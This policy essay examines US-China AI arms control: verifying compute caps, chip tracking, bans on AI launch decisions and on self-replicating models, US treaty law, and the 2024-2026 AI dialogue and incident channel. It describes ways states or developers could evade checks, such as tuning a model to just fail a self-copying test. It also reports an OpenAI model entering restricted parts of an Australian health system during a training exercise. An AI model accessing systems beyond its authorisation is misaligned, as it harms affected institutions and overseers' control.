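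Developers may not need one big site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and warns that if the method keeps improving, outsiders may lose sight of the largest runs within a decade. The start-ups' models were small by current standards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a network of very many small sites would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk. Such leaks are more likely to expose a company than a state that can keep its staff quiet.

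Some researchers want to let inspectors check a data centre's work without seeing its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, proposes installing special-purpose checking devices in data centres, along with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre could run tests on the other centres' work without exposing the underlying data. If this succeeded, it would ease the conflict between detection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe, but only at sites a government had declared. Somebody would also first have to design and build the devices.

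### Chips: the narrowest passage

AI chips are physical and countable. Making them depends on a few factories with few competitors. Only three companies produce the fast memory they need, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory, as MIRI proposes, would still work even at low thresholds, because inspectors would follow each chip separately. They also think that nobody could build a secret factory for leading chips today.

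These factories are the closest thing AI has to a boundary outside the rivals' own territory. But Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so inspections there would raise a sovereignty question that did not arise in orbit. China is also developing its own chips, as the Huawei site shows, and inspectors could follow chips from a Chinese factory only if Beijing let them in.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. That would be enough for 1,000 hidden sites that could each reach MIRI's limit in 29 days. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary firms that no one has asked about them. But knowing who owns chips does not show where they are, and a government that planned to cheat could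 best hide chips before the agreement began.

Chips can also go missing in transit, and the fewer a forbidden run needs, the easier it is to steal or smuggle enough. The analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten leaves out the graphics cards in home computers, which may matter more as algorithms improve. Chip tracking therefore works best if governments start early, while a dangerous run still needs thousands of specialised chips and the unrecorded stock is fairly small.

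### Rules about what people do with AI

Vaynman and Volpe suggest another approach for technologies in the worst category, in which states could regulate not possession but behaviour whose effects others can observe. Two candidates for regulation often come up for AI, and they differ greatly in what an outsider could see.

One is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi's 2024 statement already comes close to. The ban is easy to state, and most governments would give up little by accepting it. But no satellite can show whether a person or a program makes the decision in a command bunker, and the systems there are among a state's most secret. Lamberth and Scharre list three ways to check military software: intrusive inspections, limits on features visible from outside, and limits on hardware. Nuclear command has no useful features visible from outside and doesn't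 need much computing power, so only inspections remain, and no nuclear power is likely to allow them.

A state could easily evade the promise by giving an officer a few seconds to approve whatever the machine recommended and claiming that a human was in control. Other states might learn the truth only from a defector or after a launch. The promise would rest mainly on leaders' reluctance to give up the decision to launch. That reluctance is probably strong in peacetime and weaker in a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can respond.

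The other candidate is a ban on releasing a model that can copy itself to another computer and keep running there without human help. This is the easiest of the five rules to monitor because releasing a model means publishing its parameters. Anyone in any country can then download and test them without inspectors or satellites, and the publisher is usually named.

Testing whether a model can copy itself is harder than watching for its release. The result depends on the model's tools, the target computer's defenses and how hard the testers try, so an agreement would have to specify the test. A developer could then publish a model that just fails to copy itself under those conditions, and someone else could add the missing skill with a little extra training. A government could use a dangerous model privately, which is not a release. It could also publish one under a false name or claim that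 it had been stolen.

The main weakness of a rule about behaviour is timing. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such a rule lets states respond only after the damage is done, and think this may be tolerable. It was tolerable for the test ban, because one explosion that leaked radioactive debris did limited harm and other states could respond with a diplomatic note. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and if the model is as dangerous as the rule's drafters assume, the first violation could cause the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. A government could require tests before release, but other states would have to rely on what the developer or its government told them about a model they had never seen.

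## Executive agreement or ratified treaty

The US Senate voted on two of the four accords. It approved the test ban 80 to 19 on 24 September 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty 88 to 0 on 25 April 1967, according to Time's *Foreign Relations*. Congress did not vote on the hotline or the naval accord. A president making an AI agreement with China would have the same choice between a treaty and an executive agreement, within limits set mostly by one sentence in a 1961 law.

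### Four ways to make a promise

| Form | Who has to approve it | Legally binding? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Test ban (1963), Outer Space Treaty (1967) |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Yes | Interim agreement on strategic arms (1972) |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Yes | Hotline (1963), naval accord (1972), missile launch notices (1988), dangerous military activities (1989) |
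| Political commitment | The president or a department | No | Pledge to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit (1963) |

International law treats the three binding forms alike, as Nyarko explains in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, so China could hold the United States to a deal that one president signed alone as firmly as to a treaty. Treaties are also by far the least common of the three. According to a State Department count in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, the United States concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) found that political commitments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

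How much a president can promise alone is unsettled. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but does not mention executive agreements. The Supreme Court has upheld some, such as settlements of claims against foreign governments, but has said little about the power's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The hotline and the naval accord were fairly safe uses of the power because they mainly concerned things the president already controlled, such as a telegraph terminal in the Pentagon and the orders given to ship captains.

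The 1963 pledge on orbital weapons shows how a president can make an arms control commitment without Congress. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that a Soviet draft of a joint declaration looked too formal, according to the State Department record. Officials chose a UN resolution instead and planned a separate American statement to replace the withdrawal clause a formal agreement would have had, the Office of the Historian reports. The Senate considered the same pledge four years later as part of the Outer Space Treaty.

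### What the 1961 Act forbids

Congress used the Arms Control and Disarmament Act to create an arms control agency and to stop presidents from disarming the country on their own. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, bars any action under that law "or any other Act" that would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner". The exceptions are actions under the president's treaty-making power and those Congress permits through "further affirmative legislation".

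Agreements about conduct or communication fall outside this rule because they leave every ship and missile in place. Under the 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a strategic ballistic missile. The 1989 agreement, signed by the heads of the two countries' armed forces, dealt with soldiers who strayed across a border, dangerous uses of lasers, interference with forces in areas of special tension, and the jamming of command networks. Neither agreement went to the Senate.

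The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped their missile submarines. Nixon could have sent it to the Senate as a treaty, as he did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty he signed the same day. But it was to last only five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement, and he asked both houses of Congress to approve it by ordinary law. He signed that law on 30 September 1972.

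This left a gap of four months, in which each government promised to do nothing that the two agreements would prohibit. That promise also limited American armaments, but Congress had not voted for it. Justice Department lawyers told the White House in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) that the promise was legal anyway. They reasoned that Congress had wanted to stop presidents from acting alone, whereas Nixon was asking for its approval, and that countries normally avoid undermining a deal they have just signed. They admitted that someone could make a "technical argument to the contrary". By their reasoning, a president could start observing an AI limit on the day of signing, as long as Congress was about to consider it.

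Much of the Act's reach is open to argument:

- It does not say when a president must choose a treaty over a law. A State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that neither the Act nor the Constitution settles this, though the department had by then sent every significant arms control agreement of recent decades except one to the Senate. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) quotes that view and agrees that a law is enough. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe has argued that international agreements of this kind need the Senate's two-thirds.
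- The original text covered any obligation "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" forces or armaments. In 1994 Congress dropped the word "disarm" and added the test of military significance, so a president can now argue that a limit is too minor to need a vote.
- The same amendment changed "any other law" to "any other Act". A president's lawyer could say that the bar now covers only steps taken under an Act of Congress, and not those that rest on the Constitution alone. That reading would defeat the purpose that the Justice Department described in 1972.
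- A political commitment does not "obligate" anyone in law. In 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the country's short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and invited Moscow to make similar cuts, which it did.

Members of Congress have objected to that last route. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* describes their worry that Barack Obama would agree to nuclear reductions without asking them. The Arms Control Association replied in *Presidents Need Flexibility on Nuclear Arms Reductions* that presidents of both parties had cut the arsenal through both formal agreements and informal understandings. The association is right about the history, but this practice means that the Act restricts legally binding cuts more than informal ones.

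It is unclear whether the Act's wording covers the test ban, which prohibited certain explosions but did not limit how many bombs either country could build. Kennedy still sent it to the Senate. A president who expects a fight over an agreement may want senators to share responsibility for it, whatever the law requires. The fullest official readings of the Act come from the Justice Department, whose lawyers advise the president.

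### Speed and secrecy

An executive agreement is faster, but the difference can be small. The naval accord took effect the day Warner and Gorshkov signed it. The Senate approved the test ban seven weeks after its signing, even with committee hearings and two weeks of debate, and the Outer Space Treaty three months after its signing. The interim agreement of 1972 took longer to approve than either treaty, although it needed only simple majorities. The main risk with a treaty is that the Senate may not want to act. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force.

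A Senate vote can also force a president to make concessions at home, as it did when Kennedy needed the Joint Chiefs' support for the test ban. Bypassing the Senate avoids that bargaining, but it leaves opponents uncommitted to the agreement.

Congress has tried to ensure that it is at least told about the agreements it does not vote on. In the years before 1972, senators discovered military base agreements that presidents had kept from them. Three months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect.

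Under a 2022 amendment, in force since September 2023, the State Department must now report each month on agreements that officials have signed as well as those that have taken effect, and explain the legal authority for each. For the first time, it must also report political commitments that could have a significant effect on foreign policy. It generally has to publish unclassified texts within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service mentions a multilateral understanding on responsible military use of AI among the commitments already reported.

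Congress may learn of a deal late. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 311 agreements and commitments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it.

The amendment also has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts political commitments that rest on the authority of the Pentagon, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The law also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but does not clearly require the same for political commitments. Two defence ministries could therefore agree informally on how to handle AI accidents, or two presidents could reach an understanding in conversation, and Congress might have no right to a text.

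None of this would have ended the privacy that helped the naval accord. Its text was public from the start, but the navies kept their discussions at each yearly review private, and they could have done that equally well under a treaty.

### Which promises last

The best evidence for treaties comes from Nyarko, who followed all 7,966 agreements in the State Department's published lists from 1982 to 2012. Treaties stayed in force significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for other differences between them. Nyarko thinks this is because a president who goes to the trouble of persuading two-thirds of the Senate probably means to keep the promise, and foreign governments can see this.

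If that is the reason, the Senate vote may be more a sign of commitment than a cause of it, and sending a doubtful promise to the Senate would not necessarily make it last. According to Nyarko's summary, the study compares treaties with agreements that both houses approved, so its findings are less applicable to deals like the hotline. It also measures how long an agreement stays in force, which is little evidence of how well the parties keep it.

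American law does little to stop a president from leaving a treaty. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them, and presidents have claimed the power to withdraw without Congress where a treaty's terms allow it. When members of Congress sued Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case, and four justices called it a political question that courts should not decide.

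Presidents have since used this power to leave major arms control treaties. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and, in 2020, out of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory.

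Agreements without a Senate vote have ended in much the same way. Ronald Reagan abandoned SALT II's limits in 1986, after the United States had observed them for years without ratifying the treaty. Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, in 2018. He also withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, which Obama had joined on his own authority. Joe Biden rejoined in early 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025. The clearest practical difference between the forms is that a new president can return to an executive agreement within weeks if the other parties are willing, while reviving a ratified treaty would probably take another two-thirds vote.

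Withdrawal notice periods do not depend on legal form either. A party must give three months' notice to leave the test ban, a ratified treaty, but six months' notice to leave the naval accord, an executive agreement.

The naval accord lasted partly because the yearly review gave officers on both sides a meeting to prepare for. Cancelling the meeting required a decision that somebody would have to defend, as the Pentagon found in 1980. Regular meetings can carry an agreement through a bad year when neither government has decided to end it, but they are much less use against a president who has. Open Skies had regular flights, a commission that met in Vienna and the Senate's approval, and Trump still withdrew from it.

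The United States can observe an arms limit even after the Senate rejects the treaty that would require it. After the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban in 1999, Bill Clinton promised to continue the American moratorium on nuclear testing, the Arms Control Association reports. By 2026 the moratorium had lasted 34 years, three years longer than the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did.

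Ratification gives a treaty's meaning some protection. When the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, it attached the Biden Condition, named after then-Senator Joe Biden. This required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time, unless the Senate consented to a different reading or a new law allowed one. Senators later said that the principle applied to all treaties. A president has more freedom to reinterpret an executive agreement that neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole approved.

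### Three clauses for an AI agreement

A duty to warn of serious AI incidents would almost certainly not need a vote in Congress. It is a rule about communication, like the hotline and the 1988 agreement on missile launches. The president alone could make it binding or could leave it as a political commitment.

The harder legal problem is getting AI companies to report incidents to the US government. The government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and most of the leading AI systems belong to private companies. A president's signature on an agreement with China would not by itself give the government the power to require those reports. If existing law did not provide that power, Congress would have to pass a new law. Under the amended Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department must tell Congress when it expects an agreement to need one.

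A pledge that humans will control any decision to launch nuclear weapons could also probably rest on the president's authority. As commander of the forces, the president can already forbid them to hand that decision to a machine. The 1989 agreement is a fairly close precedent, because it restricted how soldiers used lasers but let both armies keep them.

A lawyer who disagreed would say that an automatic launch system is an armament, so a binding promise never to build one limits the armaments of the United States. The limit could be militarily significant because such a system might be the only way to strike back if an attack killed the president and everyone else with authority to order a launch. The president's lawyers would answer that giving up something the Pentagon does not want is not much of a limit. A political commitment like Biden and Xi's 2024 statement avoids the argument because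 it creates no legal obligation.

There is still a case for taking this pledge to the Senate. Senators could ask how much time and choice the president expects the human to have, and the 1988 condition would then prevent a later president from quietly reinterpreting the pledge to require less.

A cap on training compute would need Congress, though perhaps not because of the 1961 Act. The Act protects the forces and armaments "of the United States", and a company's data centre is neither. A nearby section of the U.S. Code, on what agencies must report to the State Department, also lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. That suggests Congress saw the two as different, although the section has a different purpose and defines neither term.

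The opposite argument is that the cap would also apply to the Pentagon. If the armed forces expected models above a certain size to matter in war, a ban on training them would limit the armed forces in a militarily significant way. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter defines its subject broadly, as the control of "armed forces and armaments of all kinds". Negotiators could avoid this objection by exempting military models, but China would have little reason to accept a cap that left out the Pentagon.

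Even a president who won that argument would need a law to punish companies that exceeded the cap. Some treaties take effect in American courts without further legislation, but one that restricted private research and set penalties for violations probably would not. Since both houses would have to act anyway, the simplest course might be a single law that approved the agreement and gave the government power to enforce it.

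An agreement is somewhat easier to pass as an ordinary law than as a treaty. A treaty needs 67 senators if all 100 are present. An ordinary law usually needs 60 to end debate, plus a majority in the House. The comprehensive test ban got 48 votes in 1999 and would have failed under either rule. Senators who oppose a cap would probably insist on a treaty, because 34 of them could then block it.

A law would also make it easier for the two countries to keep lowering the cap, as they would have to when algorithms improved. The Justice Department concluded in 1996 that Congress can authorise a president to agree to changes even to an arms control treaty, if the other parties consent. Congress could use that power to let the president accept lower thresholds without a new vote each time. It would probably want to set a range for them, since open-ended permission would let one president and one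 foreign government decide the limit on American companies.

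## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also promised in that time to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says the two countries' leaders have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military action, but China does not appear to have confirmed this. None of these arrangements limits what AI either country may build.

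### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American officials first sought the nuclear promise at a summit in November 2023, but according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two governments did not even arrange formal talks on it. The United States had already said in 2022 that a human would take part in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so a joint promise would have required nothing new of it. The essay suggests that this may have made the deal less attractive to Beijing, and that China may have distrusted the idea because it came from Washington. Other countries were cautious too, and in 2023 the United States dropped a similar sentence from its own declaration on military AI so that more states would endorse the rest.

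The first formal US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials said beforehand that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation, TechCentral reported. That left little to discuss on chip export controls, which interested the Chinese diplomats more than technical risks did.

Six months later Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in making the nuclear promise. Khrushchev had likewise accepted a test ban in 1963 much like the one he refused in 1962, but there is less evidence about why Xi's government changed its mind. The United States gave up nothing, since the statement repeated its existing policy. Outsiders cannot tell whether China gave up anything. In April 2025 Camp and Bachman suggested building on the statement with official talks about military uses of AI in general. The next steps came largely through the US Treasury and trade negotiators instead.

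### Two texts for one deal

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

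The two sides discussed AI again in September, during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

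The two governments announced the resulting deal separately, the White House on 25 September and Beijing the next day. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese text in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
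|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

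The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Under the usual meaning of superintelligence, a channel for "SI incidents" might cover nothing that has happened so far. The White House uses the term for AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless for now, but a later administration could read the term more narrowly. Negotiators working on a single text would have had to resolve the difference.

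Neither AI passage includes the protocol Bessent mentioned in May. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

American officials quickly set limits on the deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competition, which made aggressive joint action very difficult.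 Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, was more hopeful. He said in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability last longer than personal diplomacy would.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the deal had not listed those subjects. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

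Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human involved. These remarks come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

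Bessent's versions would have quite different effects. A rule about any military decision would cover an automatic gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship. A rule about starting major operations would let software choose every target once a general had given the order. "Involved" could mean planning the attack or just pressing a button. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

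China's official account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions or an agreement. Xi had said nearly the same at the White House in September, so his words are weak evidence of a new commitment. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a four-point joint declaration in Shenzhen. The text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a promise to talk about nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

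Beijing does not seem to have contradicted Bessent, and may think "human control" covers what he described. But if China later let software run a major operation, Washington could cite only its own account of the promise.

There appears to be no public report that the AI dialogue itself met in November, though it may have met in private. Either government could also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and the September texts do not specify who has to attend.

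### New chip rules in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Reports that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia had already raised tensions, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit did not settle the chip dispute.

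Bessent sees no conflict between restricting chips and cooperating on safety. He said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Keeping humans involved in military operations, he said, had "nothing to do with competition". He added that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but had ordered few and was "probably many years behind" with its own chips.

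Beijing responded indirectly. Xinhua's post-summit commentary, *Shenzhen "peace summit" underscores shared responsibilities of major countries* (2026), says that barriers to technological cooperation may serve "narrow geopolitical calculations" but make everyone poorer, without naming the chip rules. Chinese commentators had argued in July that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). If they are right, the controls will also make any later limit on AI harder to verify, since more chips would come from factories in China.

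Xi met Trump despite the new rules and called for coordination on AI safety. This suggests that Beijing can keep AI safety separate from the chip dispute when cooperation is limited to talks. A cap on training compute would be harder to separate, because China would be accepting a limit on how it used its chips while Washington also limited how many it could get.

### Who answers, and about what?

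The governments have not said publicly who will staff the AI incident channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it is also unclear what sort of notice they would give each other.

Christopher LaRoche criticised these gaps in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes' summary, he cites contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication and argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

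The 1963 hotline memorandum did not define an emergency either, and the line was still useful, but leaders mostly used it to discuss wars that both could see. An AI incident may at first be visible only to the company responsible or only to the victim, so LaRoche's criticism matters more for the new channel than it would have for the hotline.

Karson and Koh published a provisional design for such a channel before the September deal. They define an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, endangering life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's reliability.

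Under one proposal, the State Department could run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. One model is the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI centre could take its deputy from CAISI.

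They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The existing line between the two defence ministries also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for a runaway AI system. Officials would exchange routine messages to keep the new channel working. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need it.

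Under this design, alerts would be voluntary and contain only technical facts. The channel would leave out blame, intelligence and clearly hostile acts by states. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks cooperation might start with nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder it.

Keeping blame out of the channel should make messages easier to send. But a government that has just found an intruder in its computers mainly wants to know whether the other side sent it. Officials cannot discuss that question through the channel as designed, though a prompt technical explanation might help answer it.

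Karson and Koh admit that neither country yet has a well-developed system for collecting reports of domestic AI incidents. They would open the channel anyway, because doing so requires little and building those systems may take too long. That seems reasonable, but until the systems improve, a lack of reports through the channel will be poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### An American model in an Australian system

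In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes.

The United States and China had not yet agreed on the AI incident channel. If the channel had existed, OpenAI would first have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government. American officials would then have had to decide whether the intrusion was serious enough to mention to Beijing. By Karson and Koh's definition it almost certainly was not, since it does not seem to have endangered life or property. But they also want the channel to cover "unintended cross-border effects", which include this intrusion.

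The Australian government was the one that needed to know, so a message to Beijing would not have helped much. In September OpenAI called for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure around the world, ABC News reported. Such channels would suit this case better than a line between Washington and Beijing.

Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose the model had entered a Chinese government health database instead, and Chinese investigators had traced it to an American company. They would have seen someone in the United States accessing restricted state data, as they would in a case of espionage. If Washington then called it an accident, Beijing would have reason to doubt it, because a spy agency caught spying would want to say the same.

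Washington would be more believable if it wrote to Beijing before the Chinese had found the intrusion. It could give the times, network addresses and files involved, which Chinese engineers could check against their own records. But an early warning would be embarrassing, since it would reveal a break-in that Beijing might never have discovered.

A rule like the 1971 one on missile launches would give officials fewer excuses to say nothing. Each government could promise to report any time a model under test entered a computer system in the other country without permission, whatever the damage. A company's engineers could apply that rule without weighing the diplomatic effects.

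The rule would still depend on companies noticing and reporting such cases. A government could also misuse it by describing real spying as a failed test. Beijing and Washington should therefore give little weight to a report made only after the victim complains.

### Set beside the four accords

| | Hotline | Test ban | Orbital weapons ban | Naval accord | AI arrangements since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
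| Signed joint text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None published |
| What it applies to | A "time of emergency", undefined | Nuclear explosions in three environments | Weapons of mass destruction stationed in space | Ships and aircraft near each other | "Incidents", undefined; human control of nuclear use |
| Who has to act | Each government, for its end of the line | Each government | Each government | Captains, pilots and naval attachés | Not stated for the channel |
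| What states stopped doing | Nothing | Testing in those environments | Nothing already under way | Some harassment at sea | Nothing known |
| Can the other side see a breach? | Yes, if the line goes dead | Usually | Hardly, once a weapon is in orbit | Yes | Not if a government hides an incident |
| Regular meetings | None | None | None | Yearly | A dialogue, with no public schedule |

The AI incident channel most closely resembles the hotline, but the 1963 hotline memorandum was much more specific and even covered spare parts for the printers. The AI announcements contain only a promise to set up a channel.

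The AI dialogue could come to resemble the yearly naval review, where officers could complain that a particular ship had broken a particular rule. But the United States and China have no published rules for AI companies or armed forces that officials could use in the same way, so for now they can only exchange views.

The 2024 nuclear statement is more like the 1963 pledge to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, which governments made binding in a treaty article within four years. Nothing agreed on AI so far resembles the test ban, which required its first parties to stop something they were already doing.

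Ten weeks after the White House announcement, there was no public sign that the AI incident channel was working, but it is too early to call it late. The hotline opened ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the memorandum, and nearly five months after Moscow accepted the idea in April 1963. The longer interval is the fairer comparison, because the September deal was only an agreement to set up a channel. At that pace, the AI channel would open in February 2027.
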